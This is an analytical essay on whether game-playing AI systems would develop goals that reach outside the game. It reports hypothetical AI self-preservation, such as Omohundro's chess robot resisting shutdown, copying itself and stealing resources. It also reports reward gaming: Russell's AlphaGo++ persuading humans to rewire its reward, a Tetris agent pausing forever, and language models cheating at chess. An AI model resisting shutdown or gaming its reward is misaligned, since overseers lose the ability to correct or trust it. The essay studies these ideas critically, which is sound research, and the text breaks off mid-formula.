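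This raised the reward in the test mazes for seven of the ten sizes of cheese region and made no difference for the other three. It did not help when the cheese was always in the corner. We would expect this from the argument about R₁ and R₂, because a reward that penalises ignoring the cheese has no effect if the agent never enters a maze where the cheese is somewhere else.

### Larger models and the limits of the tests

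These experiments did not compare networks that differed only in size, and Shah and colleagues listed the effect of scale as an open question in 2022. *STEVE-1* (2023) describes an agent for the building game Minecraft that sometimes misapplied instructions, for example by punching the nearest animal after seeing a video of someone punching a cow. Its developers noticed fewer such errors with scale, but their example involves more training data, not a larger network. When told to get wood from a tree, an agent trained on less data looked up and punched the air, whereas one trained on more data walked to the tree first. Punching the air could be a failure of skill rather than the pursuit of a wrong goal.

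Greater competence could also make a wrong goal more harmful. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (Ngo, Chan and Mindermann, 2022) considers an agent that plans with a model of its environment and a biased estimate of reward. A better model of the environment would improve its plans without correcting the bias. In CoinRun, such an agent might get past more monsters on its way to the wrong end of the level.

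All of these tests use environments where the agent's inputs and actions still work. A coin in an unusual place still appears normally on the screen, and the agent can still run and jump, so researchers can see where it goes. The experiments therefore provide no direct evidence about what a chess network would pursue outside its game.

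## The dispute over whether the drive to win would reach outside the game

Because there is no direct evidence, the dispute rests mostly on thought experiments. One of the best known, about a chess-playing robot, comes from *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007). Omohundro argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will have certain "drives", meaning tendencies that are present unless someone explicitly counteracts them.

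Omohundro presented the paper at a conference in March 2008. Another speaker had ended a talk on the ethics of military robots by suggesting that some of the audience might prefer to hear about chess machines. In his own talk, which he later published as *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), Omohundro replied that even a chess robot could be harmful. He said that unless its makers designed it very carefully, it would resist shutdown, break into other machines to copy itself, and steal resources.

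### Why a chess robot might resist shutdown

A robot that values playing chess has a reason to stay on, because it can't play while switched off. Omohundro presented this as the whole argument in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence* (2016). The other drives follow in the same way. According to his *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013), the robot would benefit from more computing power, and from money to buy chess books and hire chess tutors. Copies of itself in different places would make the loss of any one copy less serious. It would also protect its goal, because it would win fewer chess games if someone reprogrammed it to prefer checkers.

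Staying switched on and getting money are instrumental goals, which the robot pursues only because they serve its goal in chess. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) generalised the idea as the instrumental convergence thesis. It holds that a few such goals are useful for a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them.

Suppose a robot wins 100 games a day and could run for another 365 days, but there is a 1 per cent chance that its owner will switch it off for good today. If the robot values the total number of games it wins, doing nothing costs it 0.01 × 36,500 = 365 wins on average. Resisting is worthwhile if it costs fewer wins than that. In general, if q is the probability of shutdown, N is the number of future wins at stake and c is the cost of preventing shutdown, the robot should resist when

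qN > c

This holds only if the robot's goal covers future games. If the goal covers only the game in progress and the owner waits until that game is over, N is zero, so the robot has nothing to protect.

The argument therefore has three premises:

- The robot has a model of the world outside the game, which includes itself and its off switch.
- It can act on that world.
- It values winning there, in a way that makes its own future matter.

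Omohundro builds much of this into his definition of an intelligent system as one that tries to accomplish a goal by taking the actions in the world most likely to accomplish it. Anything that fits the definition and has a goal like the robot's will have a reason to resist shutdown, but this doesn't establish whether a real chess program fits the definition. *The fantasies around “basic AI drives”* (2018), a critical blog post on Utrecht University's Responsible Intelligent Systems site, takes the paper to be about the kind of AI that already exists. Omohundro's talk partly supports that reading. He said that his conclusion covered almost every sufficiently powerful system, including all those discussed at the conference, because learning and self-improvement would lead them to the same design.

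Omohundro imagines a system that considers changes to its own software, evaluates whether they would serve its goal, and works around any barrier that stops it from making them. AlphaZero, by contrast, improves because gradient descent changes its weights during training, and the program never considers a change to itself.

### A Go program that discovers its computer

A program might still meet the premises if it became intelligent enough. Russell (2019), in *Human Compatible*, describes how this could happen to a Go program. He begins with the real AlphaGo, whose world is only a board with 361 points. It has no information about the computer it runs on, the code that decides who has won, or the fact that its opponent in training is a version of itself. Because that opponent improves as fast as it does, it wins about half its training games however good it gets.

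Russell then imagines a more intelligent program, AlphaGo++.

1. It rejects the hypothesis that the board is the whole world, because this leaves too much unexplained, such as where the opponent's moves come from.
2. By experiment, it works out how its computer and its own code operate.
3. It concludes that such a system would be hard to explain unless other beings existed.
4. It places stones in different patterns to see whether these beings can interpret them, and gradually develops a language.
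5. It persuades them to reprogram its reward signal so that it always receives +1.

AlphaGo++ ends up with a permanent reward and no need to win at Go. Russell's conclusion applies to a program designed to maximise its reward signal, so it doesn't describe a drive to win that extends beyond the game. Omohundro discusses the same possibility for his chess robot. If its goal is to increase a number in memory that counts its wins, it can just change the number, but this achieves nothing if its goal is to win actual games. A program that escaped from its game might therefore behave very differently depending on which goal it had.

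Russell also gives AlphaGo++ a design closer to that of a human-level AI, rather than just adding parameters to AlphaGo. It looks for explanations and runs experiments to test them. AlphaZero's training does not reward such explanations, and self-play on a sealed computer would give even a much larger network no evidence about who built it.

The stone patterns in step 4 would give the program information only if someone reacted to them in a way that affected later games. For example, an engineer might notice a strange pattern and alter the training run. But stones placed to send messages are usually bad moves, so training would tend to eliminate the habit long before anyone responded.

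AlphaGo also never spells out a death threat in stones, although frightening a human opponent into resigning could be an effective way to win. It could make the necessary moves, but more computation or a larger network would not help it find this strategy, because its model of the game does not represent people or fear. A program trained against an accurate simulation of a human player might well learn to intimidate, because the simulated player would respond to threats and intimidation would therefore win games.

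### Wanting in the behaviourist sense

Beyond what a program knows, much of the dispute is about whether it wants anything. *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, a 2023 essay by Nate Soares, uses "want" in the behaviourist sense, in which a system wants whatever outcome it reliably brings about despite varied obstacles. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which expects superintelligent AI to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like current methods.

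One of his examples is a blender. Nobody would say a blender wants to blend apples. But if someone filled it with oranges and it spat them out, crawled to the pantry, loaded itself with apples and plugged itself in, we might start to say it had a goal.

Soares argues that being able to complete long, difficult tasks is more or less the same thing as wanting in this sense. The world is large and surprises are frequent, so a system that drifts towards a new target after each one will rarely reach its original target. A successful system must keep returning to that target. He adds that the target need not be the one its developers trained it to pursue. Evolution selected humans for reproducing, yet humans invented birth control. A system that is good at overcoming obstacles might therefore be pursuing something unintended, and would treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

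The essay treats chess programs as a partial example because they reliably steer the board towards checkmate. Describing them this way also helps predict their moves. According to an essay from the Future of Life Institute, people can no longer usefully explain an engine's move by its preference for certain pieces or its difficulty with the centre, and the only explanation left is that the move leads to a win.

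MIRI's *The Problem*, a 2025 statement of its views for a general audience, uses Stockfish in the same way. Stockfish never goes easy on an opponent out of mercy or fairness. If an opponent blocks its plan, it immediately finds another, and it prepares for obstacles before they arise. MIRI argues that a superintelligent AI would be equally persistent in the real world. If its goal were to move a ball up a hill, it would treat a person in the way as an obstacle, just like a wall, and it would treat attempts to shut it down or change its goal as obstacles too.

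MIRI uses the Stockfish example for a limited purpose. It states that pursuing a goal is not enough to make a system superintelligent, since otherwise Stockfish would be superintelligent. A MIRI staff member who worked on the document explained in an online discussion that the example answers the common objections that AI will never be better than humans at cognitive tasks and that it will never pursue a goal robustly over a long period. Stockfish disproves both, at least for chess. The staff member added that if a program can do this in a game with a certain number of variables, some future program could plausibly do it in a game with vastly more. Stockfish's play shows that a program can pursue a goal relentlessly, but not how far an existing pursuit would extend.

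### When someone overturns the board

Critics object that a chess program does nothing if someone overturns the board, swaps the pieces or refuses to make its moves. They conclude that Soares faces a dilemma. If the program counts as wanting to win, wanting implies nothing about how a system will behave in the real world. If it does not, a system can make excellent long-term plans without wanting anything.

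The dilemma is less serious if one specifies which obstacles count. A chess program reliably wins despite any legal reply from a weaker opponent, but it has no response to a power cut. In this sense, it wants to win with respect to legal replies but not power cuts. Soares says that wanting is a matter of degree, and the range of obstacles a program can overcome is one way to measure it. By the standard of his own example, a chess program is still mostly like a blender, because it handles its usual inputs extremely well but does not plug itself back in.

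The objection succeeds against any argument that infers directly from Stockfish's persistence on the board that it would persist elsewhere. Every obstacle Stockfish has overcome was a chess position, so its record provides no evidence of how it would respond to an off switch.

Even within the game, AlphaGo does not always keep trying to win. Russell points out that when every move loses against perfect play, it chooses more or less at random. It does not try to trick its opponent into a mistake, because its search assumes that the opponent will make none. An observer might think it had lost the will to win. Russell prefers to describe AlphaGo as the result of an imperfect training process that rewarded winning, and calls it an oversimplification to say that AlphaGo has the purpose of winning.

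### Many goals fit the same moves

*Chess bots do not have goals*, a forum post responding to *The Problem*, makes a more general objection. It accepts that a chess program optimises winning, or something close to it, when choosing among legal moves. But many different utility functions (rules that assign a value to each outcome) would rank legal moves the same way while assigning different values to everything else.

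| Outcome | Values checkmate on the board | Values being declared the winner | Values total wins over its lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| The program gives checkmate | +1 | +1 | +1 |
| The opponent gives checkmate | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| A threat makes the opponent resign | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Someone switches the program off between games | 0 | 0 | Loses all future wins |

Self-play produces only outcomes like those in the first two rows, where the columns agree, so training cannot favour one column over another. In the same way, training in CoinRun could not distinguish between pursuing the coin and pursuing the end of the level. Only the last column gives the program a reason to resist shutdown. According to the post, any neurons devoted to the real world would be wasted, since they could have helped to choose better moves.

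The post's other arguments are weaker. One is that a chess program cannot be trying to win, because it gets no reward for winning after training. But the CoinRun agents were also no longer being trained when researchers tested them, and they still ran skilfully to the end of the level. Another is that a chess program doesn't know that successive positions come from the same game, but AlphaZero's input includes the last eight positions.

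One could argue that a network is more likely to learn a general goal of winning than one restricted to the board, because networks tend to learn simple rules and "win" is the simplest description of what the program does. This could be a good argument for an agent that already represents the outside world. For AlphaZero, though, a goal about the outside world would be more complicated than one about the board, because the network would first need some way to represent players, prizes and off switches.

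### Are chess programs safe because they can do so little?

The MIRI staff member who responded to the post has never heard anyone at MIRI say that a chess program would become dangerous with enough optimisation. Unlike the critic, the staff member attributes the safety of chess programs to their small range of possible outputs, not to a lack of goals. Someone could list every possible move in advance and check that none is likely to kill everyone, but a general system has too many possible outputs in too many situations for anyone to do this.

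Chess moves are safe mainly because nothing outside the game responds to them, and because the program has learned nothing about what its moves might do there. If someone wired those moves to a bank account, a knight move might transfer a large sum, but only by accident. The limited number of outputs cannot be the whole explanation, because a language model also chooses from a fixed list at each step, usually of tens or hundreds of thousands of word fragments. Each fragment is harmless by itself, but a sequence of them can be dangerous. Chess moves form sequences too. If a program has about 30 legal moves at each turn, there are roughly 30²⁰ possible sequences over 20 turns, or about 3.5 × 10²⁹, which is too many for anyone to check.

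The post's author came to a similar view during the discussion, concluding that the narrowness of the training matters more than the number of outputs. Another participant contrasted AlphaGo with language models, which learn about people from enormous amounts of text, and suggested that AlphaGo, with an estimated 8.2 million parameters, might be too small to contain complex ideas about the world. The point about size is weaker, because a program a million times larger would have room for such ideas but still no data from which to learn them.

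On a middle view, a chess program wants to win, but only within the space where it operates. Its inputs, outputs and training limit what it can know and come to value. By contrast, a model with broad knowledge of the world and the ability to write any text could look for solutions outside the game if developers put it under extreme pressure never to lose at chess.

| Premise | Omohundro's robot | AlphaZero, a million times larger | Broadly trained model with control of a computer |
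|---|---|---|---|
| Models the world outside the game | Yes | No, since self-play provides no information about it | Yes |
| Can act on that world | Yes | Only through whatever people connect to its moves | Yes |
| Values winning there | Yes | Its value estimate covers only the current game | Depends on its training |

The case in the last column would not necessarily end in disaster, because training such a model on ordinary chess might only make it good at chess as well. A model rewarded for never losing could also easily satisfy that reward by never playing, much as one game-playing program learned to pause Tetris indefinitely when it was about to lose. The outcome depends on which strategies the model can try and which of them training rewards. Researchers can test this case experimentally, since some language models have already cheated at chess when they had access to the computer running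 the game.

In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) worries about what happens once AI systems leave artificial environments such as the simulated Go board, because people are very unlikely to specify their objectives completely and correctly for the real world.

### Does success at long tasks require wanting?

The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano doubts that long tasks and wanting are as closely linked as Soares suggests. A system can be good at answering the question "Which action would produce the most X?" without wanting X. To test whether it wants X, someone can ask it about Y instead. If its advice about Y is equally good, the system may just be good at predicting the results of actions, while its user supplies the goal.

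Chess programs partly support his point. If a programmer reverses the sign of the values in AlphaZero's search, the program plays to lose, and nothing in it resists the change.

Christiano argues that the usual case for AI risk depends on people being unable to control or test what an AI wants. A system that pursues whatever its instructions specify, and adapts to obstacles, wants things by Soares's definition, but its users can change what it wants by changing the instructions. He thinks it is a mistake to call this "wanting" and then conclude that the system would undermine safety measures.

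Defenders of Soares reply that no one can ask for a complete plan in advance, because a plan that covered every surprise would be impossibly large. The same is true of chess, so a program has to choose its moves as the game develops. A long project therefore needs something that keeps reasoning towards the target as events unfold. Critics respond that people can ask for the best next action at every step without building a system that cares about the final result. For example, a person could review an AI's work every hour during a six-month project and reward actions that seem sensible. The AI might learn to satisfy the reviewer each hour, which could make it less dangerous and perhaps also less effective.

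Christiano expects more powerful systems to be more likely to want things. He thinks the main cause is training that rewards a system across a wide variety of situations, because wanting reward, or something that consistently goes with it, would help in all of them. AlphaZero plays extremely long sequences of moves, but always in the same kind of situation and for the same kind of reward. If Christiano is right, making it better at chess would do little to give it more general wants.

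A reviewer writing at length beneath Soares's essay accepts the link but denies that it makes disaster inevitable. A system might want both to finish a project and to act with integrity, and the second desire could be strong enough to prevail when they conflict. Developers might shape a system's desires so that turning against its developers never appeals to it. People could also choose not to build systems that pursue long-term goals on their own. The reviewer complains that the essay does not discuss these possibilities.

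### Useful goals and pursued goals

Even an agent that meets all of Omohundro's premises might not behave like his robot. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) separates three claims that arguments about instrumental goals often combine.

- Certain things, such as power, would help agents to achieve a wide range of goals.
- A wide range of intelligent agents would probably pursue those things.
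- They would probably pursue them so far that, if they succeeded, humanity would permanently lose control of its future.

Each claim is stronger than the one before. Money would help Thorstad achieve many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. The chess robot seems so dangerous partly because Omohundro gives it only one goal, so it has no reason to stop unless resisting would lose it more chess than it gained. *The Veto Variable* (2026), which builds on the convergence thesis, similarly concedes that the thesis establishes an incentive but does not predict what an agent will do.

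Thorstad also examines a mathematical version of the argument, which Alexander Turner and colleagues published in 2021. They proved that, in a certain sense, most reward functions favour actions that keep more options open. For example, an agent that cares only about where it ends up might have to choose between shutting down permanently and entering a room with three states, where it can move freely and stay in whichever state it likes best. Of all the ways to assign four different rewards to shutdown and the three room states, only a quarter give shutdown the highest reward. In the other three-quarters, the agent should avoid shutdown.

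Thorstad replies with a thought experiment in which designers replace the shutdown state with "Dreamland", ten connected states where the agent harmlessly counts sheep and can never leave. There are now 13 states, and the best one is in Dreamland in ten-thirteenths of the orders, or 77 per cent. By the same reasoning, most agents should now go there. Either designers can solve the problem by offering agents a Dreamland, or counting reward functions is a poor guide to behaviour. Thorstad favours the second answer because an agent acts on the values it has, even if most rearrangements of those values would recommend something else.

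The theorem also requires shutdown to be one of the states in the agent's decision problem. AlphaZero's problem consists of chess positions, and none of them represents the computer being off. Within the game, its play shows something like instrumental goals. It captures pieces and keeps its own pieces mobile when this helps it win, and gives up its queen when that helps more. Greater skill would make it better at judging these trade-offs, but shutdown would still not be a state in its decision problem.

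Thorstad is less convincing about advanced systems. He argues that known cases of goal misgeneralisation involve very simple agents, and that a language model can explain why collecting keys and ignoring chests would be a mistake. He also asked GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to find a cure for cancer faster, and it refused. But an agent that can describe the right goal when asked may still pursue a different one when it acts.

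### Which disagreements are about facts

The people in this dispute mostly agree about how an ordinary chess program behaves. It finds a win against almost any legal defence, and it does nothing when someone overturns the board or tries to switch it off. Soares describes this as a limited kind of wanting. *Chess bots do not have goals* reserves the word "goal" for cases where a simple description, such as "trying to win", also predicts what a system does in the wider world. The disagreement about chess programs is therefore largely about which words to use. The choice still matters, because someone who accepts that Stockfish has a goal may then assume the goal covers more than chess.

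One factual dispute is whether enough intelligence would lead a program to discover the world outside its game. A program that trains by self-play on a sealed computer lacks information about that world, which counts strongly against its discovering it. Russell's AlphaGo++ avoids this problem only because he gives it a different design and an audience that responds to the stones it plays.

The more important factual disagreements are about AI systems that already know about the world. Soares and MIRI expect that an AI that can complete long projects in the real world will also tend to work around people who try to stop it. Christiano thinks this depends on how developers train the AI, and that they may be able to redirect it. Testing a larger AlphaZero would not settle this, because it would be just as easy to switch off in either case. A useful test would need an agent that understands what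 its off switch does, can reach it, and has a goal it could not achieve if someone switched it off.

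## What changes when one agent is trained on many games

A chess program that trains by self-play learns nothing about the world outside chess, however large it becomes, so some researchers propose training one agent on many games instead. An agent trained on thousands of games would have to handle thousands of sets of rules, and might learn something that applies to all of them. Winning would also mean something different in each game, which makes it harder to say what the agent's goal would be.

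### OmegaStar

Kokotajlo (2021), in *Fun with +12 OOMs of Compute*, asks what developers could build with 2020 methods and a trillion times more computing power (12 orders of magnitude, or OOMs). One of his answers is OmegaStar, a giant version of AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the strategy video game StarCraft II.

1. AlphaStar had about 10⁸ parameters, a tenth as many as a honeybee has connections between its brain cells. OmegaStar has ten million times more, 10¹⁵, which Kokotajlo takes to be the size of a human brain.
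2. AlphaStar's training took about 10²³ arithmetic operations. With a network ten million times larger, the same amount of practice would take about 10³⁰. Kokotajlo treats this as an upper limit because larger networks seem to need less data to reach the same level.
3. The online store Steam sells about 30,000 games. OmegaStar practises each of them for as long as AlphaStar practised StarCraft, which takes 30,000 × 10³⁰ = 3 × 10³⁴ operations. Kokotajlo rounds this to 10³⁴, a tenth of his budget of 10³⁵.
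4. The rest of the budget goes on predicting text, images and video from the internet, and on talking to billions of people through a chatbot.

Kokotajlo hopes that such a large network would start to learn general skills that work across many games, instead of a separate policy for each. But OmegaStar's 10¹⁵ parameters come to about 33 billion for each of its 30,000 games, over 300 times as many as AlphaStar had for StarCraft alone. It could therefore play them all well by learning each one separately, and the only way to tell whether it had learned anything more general would be to test it on a game outside the library.

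A reviewer of the essay objects that its examples describe what goes into the systems but leave readers to imagine the results. Kokotajlo accepts that he could have argued more for those results. In *How would something like OmegaStar be transformative?*, he predicts that OmegaStar would plan, understand its strategic situation and be able to deceive people into trusting it. The person questioning him is unsure how agent-like it would be. Kokotajlo suggests working out which skills a dangerous system would need, whether training rewards them, and whether the network is large enough and trains for long enough to acquire them.

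By that test, the Steam library is much more promising than chess. Many games reward long-term planning, and some reward lying to other players. Games also depict cities, shops and wars, and contain a lot of written dialogue, so they carry information about the people who made them. But they give an agent little reason to learn that it is an AI system in training, or what its developers would do if they distrusted it. OmegaStar would more likely learn both from the internet text and the chatbot. If it turned out to be generally capable, it would be hard to tell how much the games had contributed.

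### Reward in a richer environment

In a related argument, DeepMind's *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposes that intelligence and its associated abilities can be understood as serving the maximisation of reward. For example, a squirrel that minimises hunger needs to recognise good nuts, remember where it buried them and mislead other squirrels that might steal them, so these abilities don't each need separate training.

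"Reward is enough" uses AlphaZero as its main example from AI. Earlier Go researchers had worked on openings, tactics and endgames as separate problems, whereas AlphaZero learned them all from a reward for winning. The paper conjectures that maximising reward in an environment as rich as the natural world could produce many more abilities, perhaps all of those associated with intelligence.

This argument depends mostly on the environment, so the hypothesis supports training in a richer environment rather than adding parameters to AlphaZero.

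TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence* (2021) calls the hypothesis so vague that it is almost meaningless, and says its proponents repeat it instead of offering specific evidence. This seems fair as a criticism of its practical use, since the hypothesis does not specify how rich an environment has to be and allows a successful agent to rely on undiscovered algorithms. *Reward is not enough* (2022) goes further and argues that reward maximisation does not explain the observed facts about intelligence. *Scalar reward is not enough* (2021) objects to using a single number as the reward, arguing that natural intelligence has to balance conflicting objectives and that a general AI built to maximise one number would be much more likely to cause harm, even if the method worked.

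The hypothesis in *Reward is enough* is about which abilities an agent would develop in pursuing a goal. It is separate from Richard Sutton's older hypothesis that all goals can be thought of as maximising the expected total of a reward signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) works out the conditions under which Sutton's hypothesis holds.

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, now runs Ineffable Intelligence, a company based on this approach. Kahn (2026) reports in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders,’ hiring veterans from Google DeepMind* that the company raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 to pursue superintelligence through reinforcement learning, and that three of the new cofounders worked on AlphaStar. The Decoder reports that Silver and Sutton want agents to learn from their own experience over months or years instead of training mainly on human knowledge, and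 to use world models to predict the results of their actions.

### What it means to play many games

*AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that researchers use "general" for agents that reuse very different things. AlphaZero and a later program, DreamerV3, reuse only their training methods. DreamerV3 learned more than 150 tasks with the same settings, but a new network was trained for each.

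| What the agent reuses | Example | What a new game requires |
|---|---|---|
| Training method | AlphaZero, DreamerV3 | Training a new network from scratch |
| Weights, with further training | Multi-Game Decision Transformer, which trained on 41 Atari games and was then tested on five others | Some data from the new game |
| Weights, unchanged | XLand agents | Nothing, if the inputs and controls are the same |

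The meaning of "new" also varies. Luo and colleagues describe an agent called Gamer that, after learning from about 2,400 hours of recorded play, had success rates of 34.4 and 47.9 per cent on two side quests it had never trained on. These rose to 80.0 and 83.6 per cent after it had also learned from about 1,000 hours of annotated play and then practised with rewards. But the quests belonged to a game it had trained on extensively, so the result does not show that it could play a different game. A trained policy can fail even in a new mode of the same Atari game with slightly different rules.

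### Agents trained on generated tasks

In 2021, DeepMind's XLand was the closest anyone had come to a small OmegaStar without the internet text. XLand is a simulated 3D world in which software generates the terrain, objects and goals, and varies the other players. Each agent in the final generation played about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds, with no human play to imitate. The agents could also play games that the researchers had held back from training, such as hide and seek and capture the flag. They often succeeded by experimenting, for example by moving objects around until they met the goal.

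In 2023 DeepMind followed this with AdA, short for Adaptive Agent, which it trained to improve at an unfamiliar task over several attempts. AdA's weights stayed fixed during the attempts, so it could improve only by using its memory of what had happened earlier. It adapted to new tasks within minutes, about as quickly as people did. DeepMind attributed this to a very large and varied set of training tasks, a transformer that served as memory, and a curriculum that kept tasks at the edge of the agent's ability. Larger networks, longer memories and richer sets of tasks all improved adaptation.

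These agents are good evidence that varied training can produce skill at new tasks without human data. However, the tasks differed from each other much less than commercial games do, because they all came from one simulator and had the same controls and similar physics.

### Agents trained on commercial games

Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (2026), at NVIDIA and several universities, trained NitroGen on videos of more than 1,000 commercial games. They collected 71,000 hours of online videos in which players displayed their gamepad in a corner of the screen, and used a second network to read the button presses from the display. After discarding stretches in which players did little, they had 40,000 hours of play labelled with actions. They covered the gamepad in the videos so that NitroGen could not simply copy it, then trained NitroGen to predict the player's next 16 actions from a single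 image of the screen.

One study tested transfer on two games. For each, it left the game out of the training data, trained a network on the rest, and then trained that network further on a limited amount of play from the missing game. It compared the result with a network of the same design trained only on the missing game, with the same data and computation. The broadly trained network completed 10 per cent more tasks on average, and up to 52 per cent more on one type of task when only 30 hours of play were available.

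These improvements are relative, so if the comparison network completed 40 per cent of its tasks, a 10 per cent improvement would raise this to 44 per cent and a 52 per cent improvement to about 61 per cent. Training on 1,000 other games therefore helped, but on average only a little once the network had some data from the new game.

*Game-TARS* (2025) describes a ByteDance agent that uses an ordinary keyboard and mouse. Its developers took a model already trained on images and text and trained it further on more than 500 billion tokens, including over 20,000 hours of game recordings. Some players thought aloud as they played, which gave the model examples of reasoning alongside the actions. The agent had about twice the success rate of the previous best system on Minecraft tasks, and it came close to the performance of first-time human players in 3D web games it had not trained on.

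Over 90 per cent of the recorded actions repeated the previous one, so the developers halved an action's weight in the loss with each repetition. If a player holds a key for five frames, the frames count as 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + 1/16, or about 1.9 instead of 5. This reduces the benefit of predicting that the player will repeat the last action, the shortcut that Yue and colleagues studied.

Google DeepMind's SIMA 2 (2025) also follows instructions in a range of 3D games, including some it did not train on. It is a version of the company's Gemini model, trained further on recordings of people playing.

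| Agent | Human play in training | Pretrained model | Source of the goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| XLand agents, AdA | None | None | Part of the input |
| NitroGen | 40,000 hours | Image encoder only | Whatever the recorded players were doing |
| Game-TARS | Over 20,000 hours | Vision-language model | Instruction |
| SIMA 2 | Yes | Gemini | Instruction |

The agents that handle the widest range of games thus rely heavily on human data. When Game-TARS enters an unfamiliar game, it may already have learned from text and images that doors open and that spikes are dangerous. Its success is not evidence that playing many games would teach these things to a network starting from random weights.

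### What carries over and what does not

The best evidence on the effect of breadth comes from an experiment Luo and colleagues describe, which trained agents in 120 configurations that varied the amount of data, the number of game worlds and the size of the network. More data improved play in the training games, while training on more varied worlds improved play in related games but helped little in very different ones. Early in training, the agents seemed to learn mainly how to use the controls, which helped in almost every game. Later improvements were confined to the training games and others like them.

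This suggests that much of what transfers is skill with the interface, such as steering a camera with a mouse, rather than understanding of how each world works. NitroGen's modest average gain is consistent with this. OmegaStar would have trained on many more games that resemble any new one, so it might do well on most new Steam games and still struggle with a very unusual one.

Games can also conflict with each other. In *IPR-1*, Zhang, Zhuo and colleagues (2025) trained an agent on more than 1,000 games. They give the example of the "up" key, which moves the character in some games and tilts the camera in others. Physics varies too, so a jump that clears a gap under weak gravity will fall short under strong gravity. A network that learns to respond to every gap the same way will get some games wrong, so it has to detect which physics applies.

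Zhang and colleagues replaced keys with a learned vocabulary of actions based on how things move on the screen. Actions with similar physical effects can share a code across games, while actions with different effects get separate codes. A pretrained model with 8 billion parameters proposes sequences of these codes, and a learned world model predicts where each sequence would lead and how much reward it would earn. Performance improved with the number of training games, including on games the agent had never played. They also found that agents relying mainly on prediction explored widely but did poorly at achieving goals, so a world model alone did not make an agent effective.

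A few closely related games may be enough for simple kinds of transfer. In another study that Luo and colleagues describe, a model with 4 billion parameters learned from two or three browser games and was then tested on two new ones. It completed the first task in 26 of 30 attempts at one game and 24 of 30 at the other, while the best comparison models succeeded in 19 and 12.

### How quickly a model learns a new rule

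Agents usually have to learn a new game's rules as they play, so how fast they learn also matters. Onoda, Kawano and colleagues (2026) measured this in *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?* using ARC-AGI-3, a set of small puzzle games whose rules and goals players have to discover. They identified 69 recurring rules in 20 of the games, such as that a certain tile rotates any object placed on it. They then counted how many examples of each rule a model needed before it could predict the effect.

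WARC, a model with 35 million parameters, predicts the next screen from the last three screens and actions. It was trained on recordings of people playing some games and tested on recordings of others. After every step in a new game, it compared its prediction with what happened and updated its weights.

Overall accuracy would be misleading, because copying the previous screen gets 98.8 per cent of the cells right. Onoda and colleagues therefore scored only the cells that a rule changed. A rule counted as learned once the model's average accuracy since the rule first appeared reached 70 per cent and did not fall below that again. For example, if accuracy on successive occasions is 20, 50, 80, 90, 100 and 100 per cent, the running average is 68 per cent after the fifth occasion and 73 per cent after the sixth. The rule counts as learned on the sixth occasion if the average then stays at 70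 per cent or higher.

WARC learned half the rules within 36 exposures and 62 per cent within 100, more than twice the share of any other model in the comparison. It also predicted the effects of many moves it had not seen. In the next level of the same game, its accuracy dropped slightly for key presses and much more for clicks.

When Onoda and colleagues stopped the model from updating its weights, it learned few of the new game's rules. Training on more games beforehand helped only if the model could keep updating its weights in the new game. The broad training had therefore taught it to learn new rules faster, but had not given it a general model that already covered them. AdA achieved something similar with fixed weights, using a memory that it had been trained to use on an enormous number of related tasks.

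Learning the rules is only part of playing. Onoda and colleagues excluded reaching the goal from their test because it happens only once per level. They also connected WARC, which supplied predictions, to a separate program that explored the game and decided what to try. This tripled that program's efficiency score.

### Whose goals these agents pursue

Success in a new game shows that an agent's skill has carried over, but it is little evidence that a goal has. Game-TARS and SIMA 2 receive their goals as instructions, so if SIMA 2 gathers wood in a game it has never seen, the simplest explanation is that someone asked it to. The XLand agents also took each goal as an input, and the same agent would have pursued something else if given a different input. The theorem that sufficiently general agents must contain world models applies to agents that are given goals, and it doesn't cover what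 they would do without one.

NitroGen acts without instructions, but this may not show that it has a goal of its own, because it was trained to do what players would do. It also receives only one image at a time, so it cannot keep track of an aim from a minute earlier unless the screen still shows some sign of it. Its habits may also reflect how Magne and colleagues chose the data. They removed stretches with little player input because an early version too often predicted that the player would press nothing. This left few examples of waiting in the training data, which would partly explain why NitroGen might seem eager to act.

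OmegaStar would be different, because it would learn from reward in thousands of games with different aims. In chess, training cannot distinguish a goal of giving checkmate from a more general goal of winning. Across the whole Steam library, a goal as specific as checkmate would fail almost everywhere. Training would instead favour something that works in every game, but there are several candidates:

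- The agent might work out each game's aim from the screen and pursue it only while playing that game.
- It might pursue signs of success that many games share, such as a rising score.
- It might pursue the reward signal itself.

All three goals could earn the same reward in training but lead to very different behaviour elsewhere. An agent with the first goal would have no aim once the games stopped, while one that pursued the reward signal might interfere with the computer that produces it. Christiano thinks that rewarding a system across varied situations makes it more likely to develop general wants. This applies much better to OmegaStar than to AlphaZero, but it does not show which of these goals the system would acquire.

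In *Reward is enough*, Silver and colleagues expect many different rewards to produce similar abilities. For example, whether a squirrel is minimising hunger or pain, it needs to see, move and remember. If so, two broadly trained agents could be equally good at new games and have different goals, so their skill would not show which goals they have.

The experiments on these agents mostly measure how many tasks they complete, how fast they adapt or how well they predict. The clearest tests of goals are still those on much smaller agents, such as the ones that ran past the coin in CoinRun. Researchers could run a similar test here by training an agent on hundreds of games in which collecting coins always raises the score, then placing it in a new game where coins are worthless and the instruction is to reach a door. If the agent understood the instruction and still went for the coins, the goal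 of collecting coins would have carried over along with the skill.

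## What changes when a language model is trained on games

A language model, unlike a chess network, starts game training with knowledge of people, computers and the rules of many games. If developers also give it control of a computer, it meets two of the three premises of Omohundro's argument about the chess robot. Researchers can then test what game training adds to its skills and its aims.

### Reasoning gains from simple games

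Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SPIRAL*, applied self-play to language models. One model plays both sides of three text games: tic-tac-toe, a negotiation over resources, and Kuhn poker, which uses only three cards. On each turn it writes out its reasoning and then a move. The only reward is the result of the game, R, which is +1, 0 or −1. Training makes everything the model wrote in a game more or less likely according to

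A = R − b

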